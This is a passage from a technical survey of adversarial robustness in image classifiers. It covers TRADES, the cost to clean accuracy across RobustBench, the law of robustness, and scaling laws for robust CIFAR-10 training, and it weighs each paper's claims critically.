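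Self-training can also protect clean accuracy, because the new classifier has to agree with the ordinary one on many more inputs. In the staircase example, this keeps the curve near the straight line where labelled data are sparse. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that self-training achieves the best possible robust error without raising clean error above that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training at every size of labelled set they tried, and the gains were largest for small sets. They took the extra images from Tiny Images, a large collection from the web.

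When there are no suitable unlabelled images, designers can train a generative model on the labelled ones and use its output. Bartoldson and colleagues relied on generated images for their record CIFAR-10 network. The reason this works is less obvious, because the generator was trained only on photographs that the classifier could also have used. Generated data wouldn't help in the Gaussian problem, since a generator that estimated the means from the same examples would reproduce the errors in those estimates. With photographs, the generator presumably captures regularities that adversarial training on 50,000 images misses. Poor images or wrong labels would limit the benefit.

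### The TRADES loss and its weight β

Labels are needed to make a classifier accurate, but not to make it stable. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) uses this to split robust error into an ordinary learning problem, which needs labels, and a part that unlabelled inputs can reduce. TRADES, the training loss that Zhang and colleagues derived from natural error and boundary error, has the same two parts:

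minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ L( f(x), y ) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's probabilities for the clean image, p₁ to p_K, with those for the altered image, q₁ to q_K:

D = −( p₁ · log q₁ + … + p_K · log q_K ).

D doesn't involve the label y, so the second term also works on unlabelled images. The attacker looks for the change that moves the prediction furthest, whether or not the prediction was right. At δ = 0 the gradient of D is zero, because D is smallest when q = p. The attack therefore starts by adding a little random noise to the image.

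A constant classifier minimises the second term. If a network gives "frog" a probability of 1 for every input, then D = −log 1 = 0, the lowest value D can take. Only the first term prevents this outcome, because the network's loss is infinite on every photograph that is not of a frog.

Common implementations replace D with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which subtracts the value D would have if q equalled p. The second term is then zero for any network with a constant output, such as one that gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 10%. That network's first term is log 10, or 2.30, so its total loss is 2.30 for every β. Suppose a useful network has a clean loss of 0.5 and an average divergence of 0.1. Its total loss is 0.5 + 0.1β, which is higher than the constant network's once β exceeds about 18. Training would normally prevent this by reducing the divergence, which would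 raise the clean loss.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked each version with 20 steps of projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.031. The last column gives the points of robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost, relative to the previous row.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
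| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.5 |

As β increases, each lost point of clean accuracy brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. The gain is more than six points between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, but half a point between 3 and 5. AutoAttack would lower the robust accuracy figures. On MNIST, at a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%.

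The choice of loss can also change the tradeoff itself, not just a network's position on it. On a larger network, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack. With β = 6, TRADES had 84.92% clean accuracy, 2.4 points below Mądry and colleagues' network, and 56.61% robust accuracy, more than nine points above it.

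### The accuracy cost across the leaderboard

VanillaBench, published in July 2026, measures how much clean accuracy robust networks lose in practice. For 186 robust networks from RobustBench, Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of an ordinary network from that of the robust one. One comparison uses an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. Another uses the best ordinary network listed for the dataset, whatever its architecture. The table gives the mean gap in percentage points.

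| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Gap to matched architecture | Gap to best ordinary network | Same gap, ten most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

The matched comparison gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to robust training than a comparison with the best ordinary networks does. Those networks reach 99.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, partly because of newer architectures and, in some cases, much larger training sets. Someone who chooses a robust network over the most accurate one available gives up the full difference in accuracy, but robust training causes only part of it.

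The accuracy loss at the same budget is more than twice as large with a hundred classes as with ten. A shortage of data could explain this, since CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 and therefore a tenth as many per class. Closer resemblance between classes could also explain it, and VanillaBench can't separate the two causes.

On every dataset, the ten most robust networks are closer in clean accuracy to the best ordinary network than the average entry is. If greater robustness always lowered accuracy at a fixed rate, they would be further away. Newer entries combine better training with larger networks and often more data, which can raise both clean and robust accuracy. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

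Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 are proxies because nobody had published a clean accuracy for the exact design. Many of the best entries use WideResNet-70-16, which is matched with WideResNet-40-8, a much smaller network with 95.34% accuracy. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 may well be more accurate, in which case the true gap is larger. Compared with the same proxy, one robust CIFAR-10 network at the ℓ2 budget even appears to be 0.17 points more accurate. With exact matches only, the mean gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, where only ten networks have exact matches. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, but their ordinary versions come from older training recipes, which also makes the gap look smaller.

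About a quarter of the robust networks on CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞) and CIFAR-100 used additional training images, while the architecture-matched baselines generally did not. With equal data, the accuracy gap for those networks would probably be larger.

The newest network in the collection dates from 2024, so the averages describe the field's history better than its current methods. Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. The tables are more credible, since the most robust network on the list has 93.6% clean accuracy.

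### Recent claims to raise both accuracies

Researchers are still looking for ways to train robust networks while losing less accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) proposes a network that receives the attacker's budget as a second input. A small added component uses the budget to rescale and shift the network's internal signals. Training draws a budget at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and attacks the image at that budget. The additions increase the parameter count by 4.6% and inference FLOPs by less than 0.1%.

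The table shows their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. "Set to 8/255" means the network receives 8/255 as its second input.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Gradient attack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 31.29% |
| New network set to 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% | – |
| New network set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% | 25.28% |

The paper's main comparison lists 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under the gradient attack for the new network. These figures come from two different settings, and a defender who doesn't know whether an image has been attacked can't know which to use. With the setting fixed at 8/255, the network still beats adversarial training on clean accuracy and under the gradient attack. Under AutoAttack it is six points worse, and on a WideResNet with 28 layers and width 10 it is 13 points worse, at 24.47%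 against 37.51%. The paper nevertheless claims that the network matches or surpasses the best baseline under all the attacks tested.

Hou and Liu's baseline is also weak. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained an 18-layer network with the same basic method and budget, and measured 46.74% under AutoAttack, 15 points higher than Hou and Liu's version. The stronger attack already overturns the claimed gain in robustness, without more data or computation.

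*Robust Alignment* makes a more modest, better-supported claim. It examines training images so close to the decision boundary that a change of 0.8/255 can flip their predicted label. Attacking these images less strongly during training had almost no effect on the network's final robustness but could improve its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all other images badly damaged robustness.

Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller, fixed budget for images near the boundary. It also adds a term to the loss. Training makes two randomly varied copies of an image, a and b, and alters them within the budget to give a′ and b′. For a mixing weight t between 0 and 1, the added term encourages

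f( t · a′ + (1 − t) · b′ ) ≈ t · f(a) + (1 − t) · f(b).

This trains the network to change its output gradually between altered versions of an image, whereas ordinary adversarial training trains it to give the same answer for all of them. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Cons-AT, an earlier method, also attacks two copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar predictions.

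| Training method | 18 layers, clean | 18 layers, AutoAttack | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

RAAT does better than plain adversarial training in both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, by about a point or less. On the 18-layer network, its lead over Cons-AT is 0.27 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 under AutoAttack, about the size of the variation between runs. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger recent method, on another 18-layer network raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

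The methods in these comparisons all train on the standard training set alone, but they use different amounts of computation. Attacking two copies of each image roughly doubles the computation of plain adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues name computing efficiency as an open concern. Cons-AT needs similar computation, so it is the fairest baseline in the table for the 18-layer network, and the gain over it is too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement over ReBAT may be real, but nobody has shown that it would remain if ReBAT used the same amount of computation.

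It is also unclear whether the gain would persist with millions of generated images. RAAT's added term constrains the network between its training images, and extra images would supply some of the same constraint directly. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's collection is a much larger network with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, 6 and 24 points above RAAT's best figures in the table.

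## Why robust networks need more parameters

A network that is large enough to classify ordinary images well can be too small for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues showed this on MNIST by training one simple design at a series of sizes. The smallest version had about 13,000 parameters, in two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters (small grids of weights that slide over the image), followed by a layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters and units, which roughly quadrupled the parameter count each time.

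Even a small network could become accurate with ordinary training, but small networks trained adversarially at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 ended up predicting the same digit for every image. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) estimate from a graph published by Mądry and colleagues that accuracy under attack jumps from about 10%, the level of a constant classifier, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reaches about 95% at 3 million. Under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried, a network of that largest size had 89.3% accuracy, compared with 98.8% on clean images.

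The training loss helps explain why a small network can collapse into a constant classifier. A network that gives all ten labels the same probability for every image has a loss of 2.30, and no attacker can raise it. If a small network can't get its average loss under attack below 2.30 by using the image, it does best by ignoring the image.

Mądry and colleagues use a drawing to explain why robust networks need more capacity. A straight line separates two sets of points, but it cuts through some of the squares around them, which show how far an attacker can move each point. Separating the squares takes a more winding boundary, which a small network may be unable to represent. Their experiment doesn't settle whether the small networks had this limitation, because training may have failed to find better weights.

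Their large MNIST networks showed a milder version of the same behaviour. Each label's score includes a bias, a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the image. After adversarial training these biases were far from equal, possibly because some digits are easier to attack and the network learns to predict them less often.

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a standard network with one ten times as wide, which has about a hundred times as many weights in most layers. Each network was trained in three ways, on clean images, on images altered by a single step that used the full perturbation budget, and on images altered by seven steps of projected gradient descent. The last column gives accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255.

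| Training | Width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | standard | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean images | ten times | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | standard | 87.4% | 0.0% |
| One-step attack | ten times | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step attack | standard | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Seven-step attack | ten times | 87.3% | 45.8% |

In this comparison, the larger network mainly recovered accuracy on ordinary images. With seven-step adversarial training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1. It also reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training from 13.3 points to 7.9.

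Greater size did not make the networks trained on the one-step attack robust to the 20-step attack. The wide network classified 95.1% of images correctly under the one-step attack but none under the 20-step one. A one-step attack produces such a narrow range of altered images that a network can learn to handle only those.

### Problems where every simple classifier is fragile

Schmidt and colleagues attribute low robustness to too few examples, and Bubeck and colleagues attribute it to the computation needed to find a robust classifier. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, considers a different cause, that a robust classifier may have to be more complex than an accurate one. If so, no amount of data or training time would produce a robust classifier from a family of simple ones. The conflict between accuracy and robustness would then come from training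 classifiers that are too simple, and more complex ones could avoid it.

In one of Nakkiran's examples, each feature is either +1 or −1 and equals the label 51% of the time. With 10,000 features, a classifier that adds them up is right 97.7% of the time. The sum averages 200 in the direction of the label, but an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift it by 5,000. Using fewer features makes the sum harder to attack but less accurate, and a single feature gives 51% clean and robust accuracy. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has substantial error under attack, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. Rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them undoes the attack and gives 97.7% robust accuracy. Rounding also works in a problem with the same kind of features that Schmidt and colleagues analysed.

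Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on MNIST and found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters cut off pixel values below a threshold, which removes small changes to dark pixels. When the researchers built such features into networks by hand and skipped the adversarial training, an attack fooled the networks on every test image.

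Rounding adds little complexity, so Nakkiran constructed a second problem in which robustness requires a far more complex classifier. Like Prach and Lampert's later problem, it has a string of random bits, a fixed table that gives each string its label, and one easy coordinate that also reveals the label. The easy coordinate is 0 for one label and ε for the other, with ε < ½. A classifier that uses only this coordinate has 100% clean accuracy and needs one threshold. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε (an ℓ∞ perturbation) can erase the label information in the easy coordinate but not the bits, so a robust classifier needs the table.

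Prach and Lampert considered the difficulty of learning the table from too few examples. Here the designer may know the whole table but still has to store it in the network. A table with 30-bit inputs has about 1.07 billion entries. If each weight takes up 32 bits, a network with p weights can be set in at most 2^(32p) ways, far fewer than the number of possible tables unless p is large. Counting how many tables each setting can approximate gives an upper limit on robust accuracy for practically every randomly filled table.

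| Weights | Highest possible clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 50.3% |
| 1 million | 100% | 60% |
| 10 million | 100% | 81% |
| 34 million | 100% | 100% |

A constant classifier has about 50% robust accuracy here, and a network with a thousand weights that uses the bits does almost no better. Nakkiran proves more generally that a classifier whose running time is less than exponential in the number of bits can do practically no better under attack than guessing.

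Nakkiran concedes that a random table is unlikely to occur in nature, but the argument requires only a rule that is too hard for the networks in use. It is not known whether recognising a slightly altered photograph involves such a rule. The easy coordinate corresponds to the non-robust features that Tsipras and colleagues describe. In their example, however, no robust classifier can be as accurate as the non-robust one, whereas here a large enough classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

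### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke give a size requirement that doesn't depend on a specially built rule. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each an input of d numbers with a label between −1 and 1. The labels contain some noise, meaning that the input doesn't fully determine them. Let ν² be the variance of this noise, and suppose the model's average squared error on the training examples is below ν² by an amount γ. Under assumptions discussed below, the model's Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm is then, with high probability, at least

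L ≥ C · (γ/ν) · √( nd / p ),

where C stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors. Fitting n examples generally takes about n parameters. Fitting them with a function that changes slowly takes about nd.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. Without C and γ/ν, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is √3072, or about 55, for a network with one parameter per image, and 1.7 for the WideResNet with 53 million parameters. The theory scales inputs so that two typical ones are about 1 apart. An image with a score of 1 could then have a certified radius of at most 0.018 in the small network and 0.59 in the large one.

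These numbers only illustrate how the bound scales. One version of the proof includes a factor of 1/100, which would reduce 55 to 0.55. The right value of d is also uncertain, because photographs make up a small part of the possible combinations of pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an "effective dimension", roughly the number of independent ways in which images vary. They cite estimates of slightly over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. With a dimension of 40, the figures for CIFAR-10 drop to 6.3 and 0.19.

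"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiment, and calls the exercise highly speculative. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd, the product of the two, is between about 1 and 10 million. The networks became robust somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, the paper assumes an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values and arrives at 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times more than any network then trained robustly on it. An estimated dimension of 40 would instead give about 560 million, which was already within the usual range. The law therefore can't be used to determine whether existing ImageNet networks are too small.

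### Why a smooth function cannot memorise noise

The argument behind the law is short if the labels are random, +1 or −1, and the model has to match them exactly:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. On suitable data its values cluster around a single number, so it can't be +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share. At least one of these values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
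2. Roughly half of the n examples carry the label for which the function has this low probability. The chance that it fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A family of models with p parameters contains about exp(p) functions that differ noticeably from one another. The chance that any of them fits is at most exp(p − nd/L²).
4. This chance is negligible unless p is at least nd/L², and rearranging gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

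The clustering in step 1 is the assumption called isoperimetry. For any function f with Lipschitz constant L, it requires that

probability that f(x) is at least t away from its average ≤ 2 · exp( −d·t² / (2cL²) ),

where c is a constant of the distribution. With d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 1, a function differs by 0.1 or more from its average on fewer than one input in two million. On such data, every slowly changing function is nearly constant. With L = 10 the formula gives a limit above 1, so the function is free to vary.

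High-dimensional normal distributions and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy isoperimetry. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, for example one for each class. A smooth function can then take a different value on each class, but it still can't fit random label errors within a class. Nobody has established that photographs are distributed this way.

The law also requires the model to fit the training data below the noise level. Suppose the labels are ±1 and someone has flipped 10% of them at random. The best prediction from the input alone is +0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other, and its average squared error is 0.36, the noise level. Only a model that has begun to memorise flipped labels can do better on the training examples.

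The law therefore does not apply to a constant function. When the classes are equally common, the constant 0 has an average squared error of 1, far above the noise level of 0.36, so it can have a Lipschitz constant of zero and a single parameter. The law does not apply to the ±0.8 predictor either, although no function is more accurate. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a designer can avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training at the noise level, and they cite earlier experiments that support stopping early. Without noise, a small, smooth and perfectly accurate model might exist.

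The law also assumes a limit on the size of the weights, because one real number with enough digits can encode any amount of information. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter, which may be as large as 2 to the power 2^d. With a suitable value of that parameter, the network fits at least three quarters of a set of random labels, and its Lipschitz constant grows only as d^1.5. Computers store each weight in a few bytes, so the assumption is mild in practice. If only s of the p weights are non-zero, the law still holds with s in place of p, apart from a logarithmic factor.

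### What remains without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption about the data and require only that inputs lie within a bounded region. The bound weakens to a constant times √(n/p), so a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. For CIFAR-10, that would be 50,000 parameters rather than 154 million, again leaving out constants. They consider this closer to what happens in practice, since networks with about a million parameters can fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly.

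Wu and colleagues also prove that any function that fits the data below the noise level, however many parameters it has, must have a steepness of at least a constant times n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension. When enough points fill a bounded space, some inputs with conflicting noisy labels must lie close together, and a function that fits both has to be steep. For 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 1.004 with d = 3,072 and 2.95 with d = 10, so it matters only if the effective dimension is very low. Wu and colleagues suggest that removing training data might then improve robustness. Their suggestion assumes that the network fits the noise, and in Prach and Lampert's tests more data improved robust accuracy.

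### Classifiers and new inputs

The original law limits the steepest slope of a score, which is an awkward quantity for a classifier because rescaling the scores changes it but not the predictions. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with class stability, which is Fawzi and colleagues' average distance to a change of predicted label. Suppose a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest true error that any classifier in its family can reach. Under isoperimetry and some technical conditions, its class stability is then at most about

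√( p / (nd) ).

For the two CIFAR-10 networks above, this gives 0.018 and 0.59, the inverses of the earlier figures. The result is more informative than the original because it concerns typical inputs. A function can have a huge Lipschitz constant because it is steep in one place far from any image, but a low class stability means the boundary is close to many inputs.

The proof for class stability covers finite families of classifiers, including networks whose weights take a limited set of values. For weights that vary continuously, von Berg and colleagues use the average score margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, which never exceeds class stability. A constant classifier has infinite class stability, but this version of the law does not apply to it either, because its training error is too high.

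They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, then measured how much each input had to change to alter the prediction. Wider networks were more stable, up to a plateau. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, because the theorem sets an upper limit on stability, and stability can rise with width for other reasons while staying far below that limit. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks were also poor classifiers, with about 50% test accuracy.

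Both versions of the law concern how a model fits its training examples. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, ask what follows for robust error on new inputs, a connection that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. Part of their argument is simple. An attacker who can move an input by a distance ρ can change the score by at most L·ρ, so a model with average squared training error E has a robust training error of at most

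( √E + L·ρ )².

Even without an attack, the model's error on new inputs can't be below the noise level. If 10% of the labels are flipped, a model with E = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1 has a robust error of at most 0.09 on the training set but at least 0.36 on new inputs. A smooth model that has memorised noise therefore looks much more robust on the training set than it is.

More and colleagues derive lower bounds on L from this gap. Over all smooth functions, the bound is again of order n^(1/d). For functions with small robust loss, the bound also depends on the attacker's radius. Neither bound directly involves the number of parameters, and More and colleagues note that including it requires a further assumption such as isoperimetry. Their results therefore give no reason to expect a larger network to be more robust on new inputs.

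### Why enough parameters do not guarantee robustness

Adding parameters lowers the smallest Lipschitz constant that the law permits, but training may still produce a much steeper function. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network in different ways without changing its number of parameters, and its accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to 45.8%.

Even a model that reaches the permitted minimum can be useless. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters can be enough by describing a function that stores all n training examples and places a smooth bump around each. The bump equals the example's label at its centre and falls to zero within a distance of 1. For CIFAR-10, this would take about 154 million parameters. On evenly spread high-dimensional data, the function fits every label, including the noise, with a small Lipschitz constant. But two random points on a high-dimensional sphere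 of radius 1 are about 1.4 apart, so practically every new input lies outside all the bumps, where the function is constant at 0.

Even if a network has enough parameters, ordinary training methods may not make good use of them. Von Berg and colleagues cite earlier proofs that extra parameters are sufficient in one simplified model of neural networks and insufficient in another, and they leave the question open for classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the ability to fit the training set is probably not the main limit on robustness, since Schmidt and colleagues' network fitted it robustly and still did badly on test images under attack. Adding parameters to such a network can help only by improving its answers on new images, which none of these theorems guarantees.

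## What larger models have gained in robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained CIFAR-10 WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, to find out how much a larger network helps on new images. They used generated training images, so they could vary the number from 5 million to 100 million and show each network almost every image only once.

They also varied the quality of the images, measured by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means the two sets are more alike. Three image generators at different settings produced seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65.

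### A formula for robust loss

For images of perfect quality, with an FID of zero, their main formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

L is the TRADES loss on the test set, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The term A/N^α is the loss due to the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images.

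The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Doubling the network's size therefore reduces the first term by about 15%, and doubling the number of images reduces the second term by about 15% as well.

For imperfect images, the formula multiplies E by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^−0.28. Worse images therefore raise E, the loss that scaling cannot remove, and lower B, which makes each additional image less useful. With the best generator, E becomes 0.56 and B becomes 7.53.

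Training takes about 7,822 · N · D FLOPs. A training iteration takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, so each pass uses about 290 operations per parameter. The number per parameter is this high because convolutional layers apply the same weights at many positions. The usual estimate for language models is 6 · N · D, with D counted in words or pieces of words.

Since α and β are nearly equal, a designer with a larger computing budget should increase network size and the number of images at about the same rate. With the best split between the two, ten times as much computation removes about 24% of the loss above E. If the images are poor, with an FID of 35.54, most of the added computation should go into a larger network.

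### The predicted ceiling

To turn loss into accuracy under attack, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their training runs:

accuracy = 125.75% − 74.96% · L.

Setting L to the loss that remains after unlimited scaling gives the highest accuracy for each image quality.

| FID of the training images | Remaining loss | Predicted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 6.79 | 0.67 | 76% |
| 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
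| 0 (hypothetical) | 0.48 | 90% |

The often-quoted ceiling of 90% therefore requires a generator that doesn't exist yet. With the best one in the study, the limit is 84%.

The 90% ceiling is also an extrapolation. None of the runs used to fit the line came close to a loss of 0.48, and the line can't hold everywhere because it gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss. An alternative formula in the same study puts E at 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to 87%. The 90% figure, however, agrees with the estimate from the small study of human raters.

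Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 training FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect images. That computation would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. According to the fitted formula, the best use of it would be a network with about 3 trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion images. The network's predicted accuracy is 88.7%, about a percentage point below the ceiling.

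### Training a smaller network on more images

The formula was more immediately useful for showing that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. That network, a WideResNet-70-16 from 2023, had 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation on a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, which reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.11% on clean images. It needs less than a third as many operations as the older network to label an image.

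The fitted formula shows why the smaller network can do better. The computation needed to train a network of 267 million parameters on 100 million images could instead train one of 79 million parameters on 338 million images. The table gives the predicted losses with the best generator.

| Parameters | Training images | Loss due to network size | Loss due to limited data | Remaining loss | Total |
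|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 0.733 |
| 79 million | 338 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.561 | 0.728 |

The smaller network's size raises its loss by 0.021, while the additional images lower it by 0.027. The net reduction corresponds to only about 0.4 points of accuracy, but the smaller network uses much less compute at inference.

A designer can train a network smaller than the one that makes the best use of the training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that a network half that size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more training computation. The smaller network needs about 2.2 times as many images, but half as much computation to process each one. The extra training is usually worthwhile for a classifier that will label billions of images.

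Shrinking the network further quickly increases the computation needed to match the optimal network's loss. By the published constants, a network a quarter of the optimal size needs about twice the training computation, and one an eighth of the size needs about eight times as much. Below about a twentieth of the optimal size, a network cannot match that loss with any number of images, because the loss due to its size alone exceeds the optimal network's losses from size and data combined.

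Even these figures may be too favourable to small networks. Small networks trained on many good images did worse than the formula predicted, so the researchers excluded from the main fit runs with fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million good images. Including them changed the constants only slightly. The 79-million-parameter result supports only a moderate reduction in size.

In their largest run, they trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million images, counting repeats, using more than 10^21 FLOPs. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Going by the shallower versions, this network has about 365 million parameters, more than four times as many as the 79-million-parameter network, and its robust accuracy is about two points higher. The formula predicts that another tenfold increase in training computation would add only about 2.4 points.

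### How little computation adds by itself

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found even slower growth. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million parameters, and varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some runs also used a million generated images. The best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation grew in proportion to

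FLOPs^0.01.

With this exponent, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, for example from 60% to 61.4%. Estimated carbon emissions grew as FLOPs^0.95, so they would rise almost ninefold.

Extrapolating this law would overestimate the computation needed for higher accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues' best network reached 60.14%. Even if the exponent were 0.015 before rounding, reaching 73.71% would take about 800,000 times as much computation under this law. Bartoldson and colleagues reached it with perhaps a few dozen times the computation of the earlier team's longest runs, mainly because they had hundreds of millions of generated images. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that accuracy grew faster with computation when they added generated images, and that network size then mattered more.

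They say ordinary training gains much more from computation but give no growth rate for ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison. Making their CIFAR-10 network ten times as wide reduced the clean error of ordinary training by about a third, from 7.3% to 4.8%. With adversarial training, the same change reduced error under attack by only about 4%, from 56.3% to 54.2%.

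The table shows how much results can differ between CIFAR-10 networks of the same size. All figures are for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Parameters | Training | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | Debenedetti and colleagues' reproduction of a 2021 method | 59.92% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | The same method, as originally reported | 63.58% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | Record holder from 2023, with better generated images | 70.69% |
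| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | Bartoldson and colleagues | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | about 365 million | Adjustment after adversarial training | 75.28% |

The first three networks have the same architecture, but their robust accuracies span almost 11 points. Debenedetti and colleagues checked their code and settings but couldn't close a gap of more than 3.6 points between their result and the original. Small details of training can therefore matter more than a large increase in size.

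The last entry is the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's collection, which ends in 2024. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a step that designers add to a network after adversarial training. For each channel of internal signals, the step computes the mean and standard deviation over the training set. Before each activation function, it replaces signals close to the mean with the mean, which blocks small variations that an attacker might exploit.

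The added step raises robust accuracy about a point and a half above that of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, with the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy. However, a signal that the step has replaced no longer responds to small changes in the image, so its gradient is zero. This gives gradient attacks less information, which can make a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack's Square Attack doesn't use gradients, but a stricter test would also attack the network using gradients computed without the added step.

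### Larger networks on ImageNet

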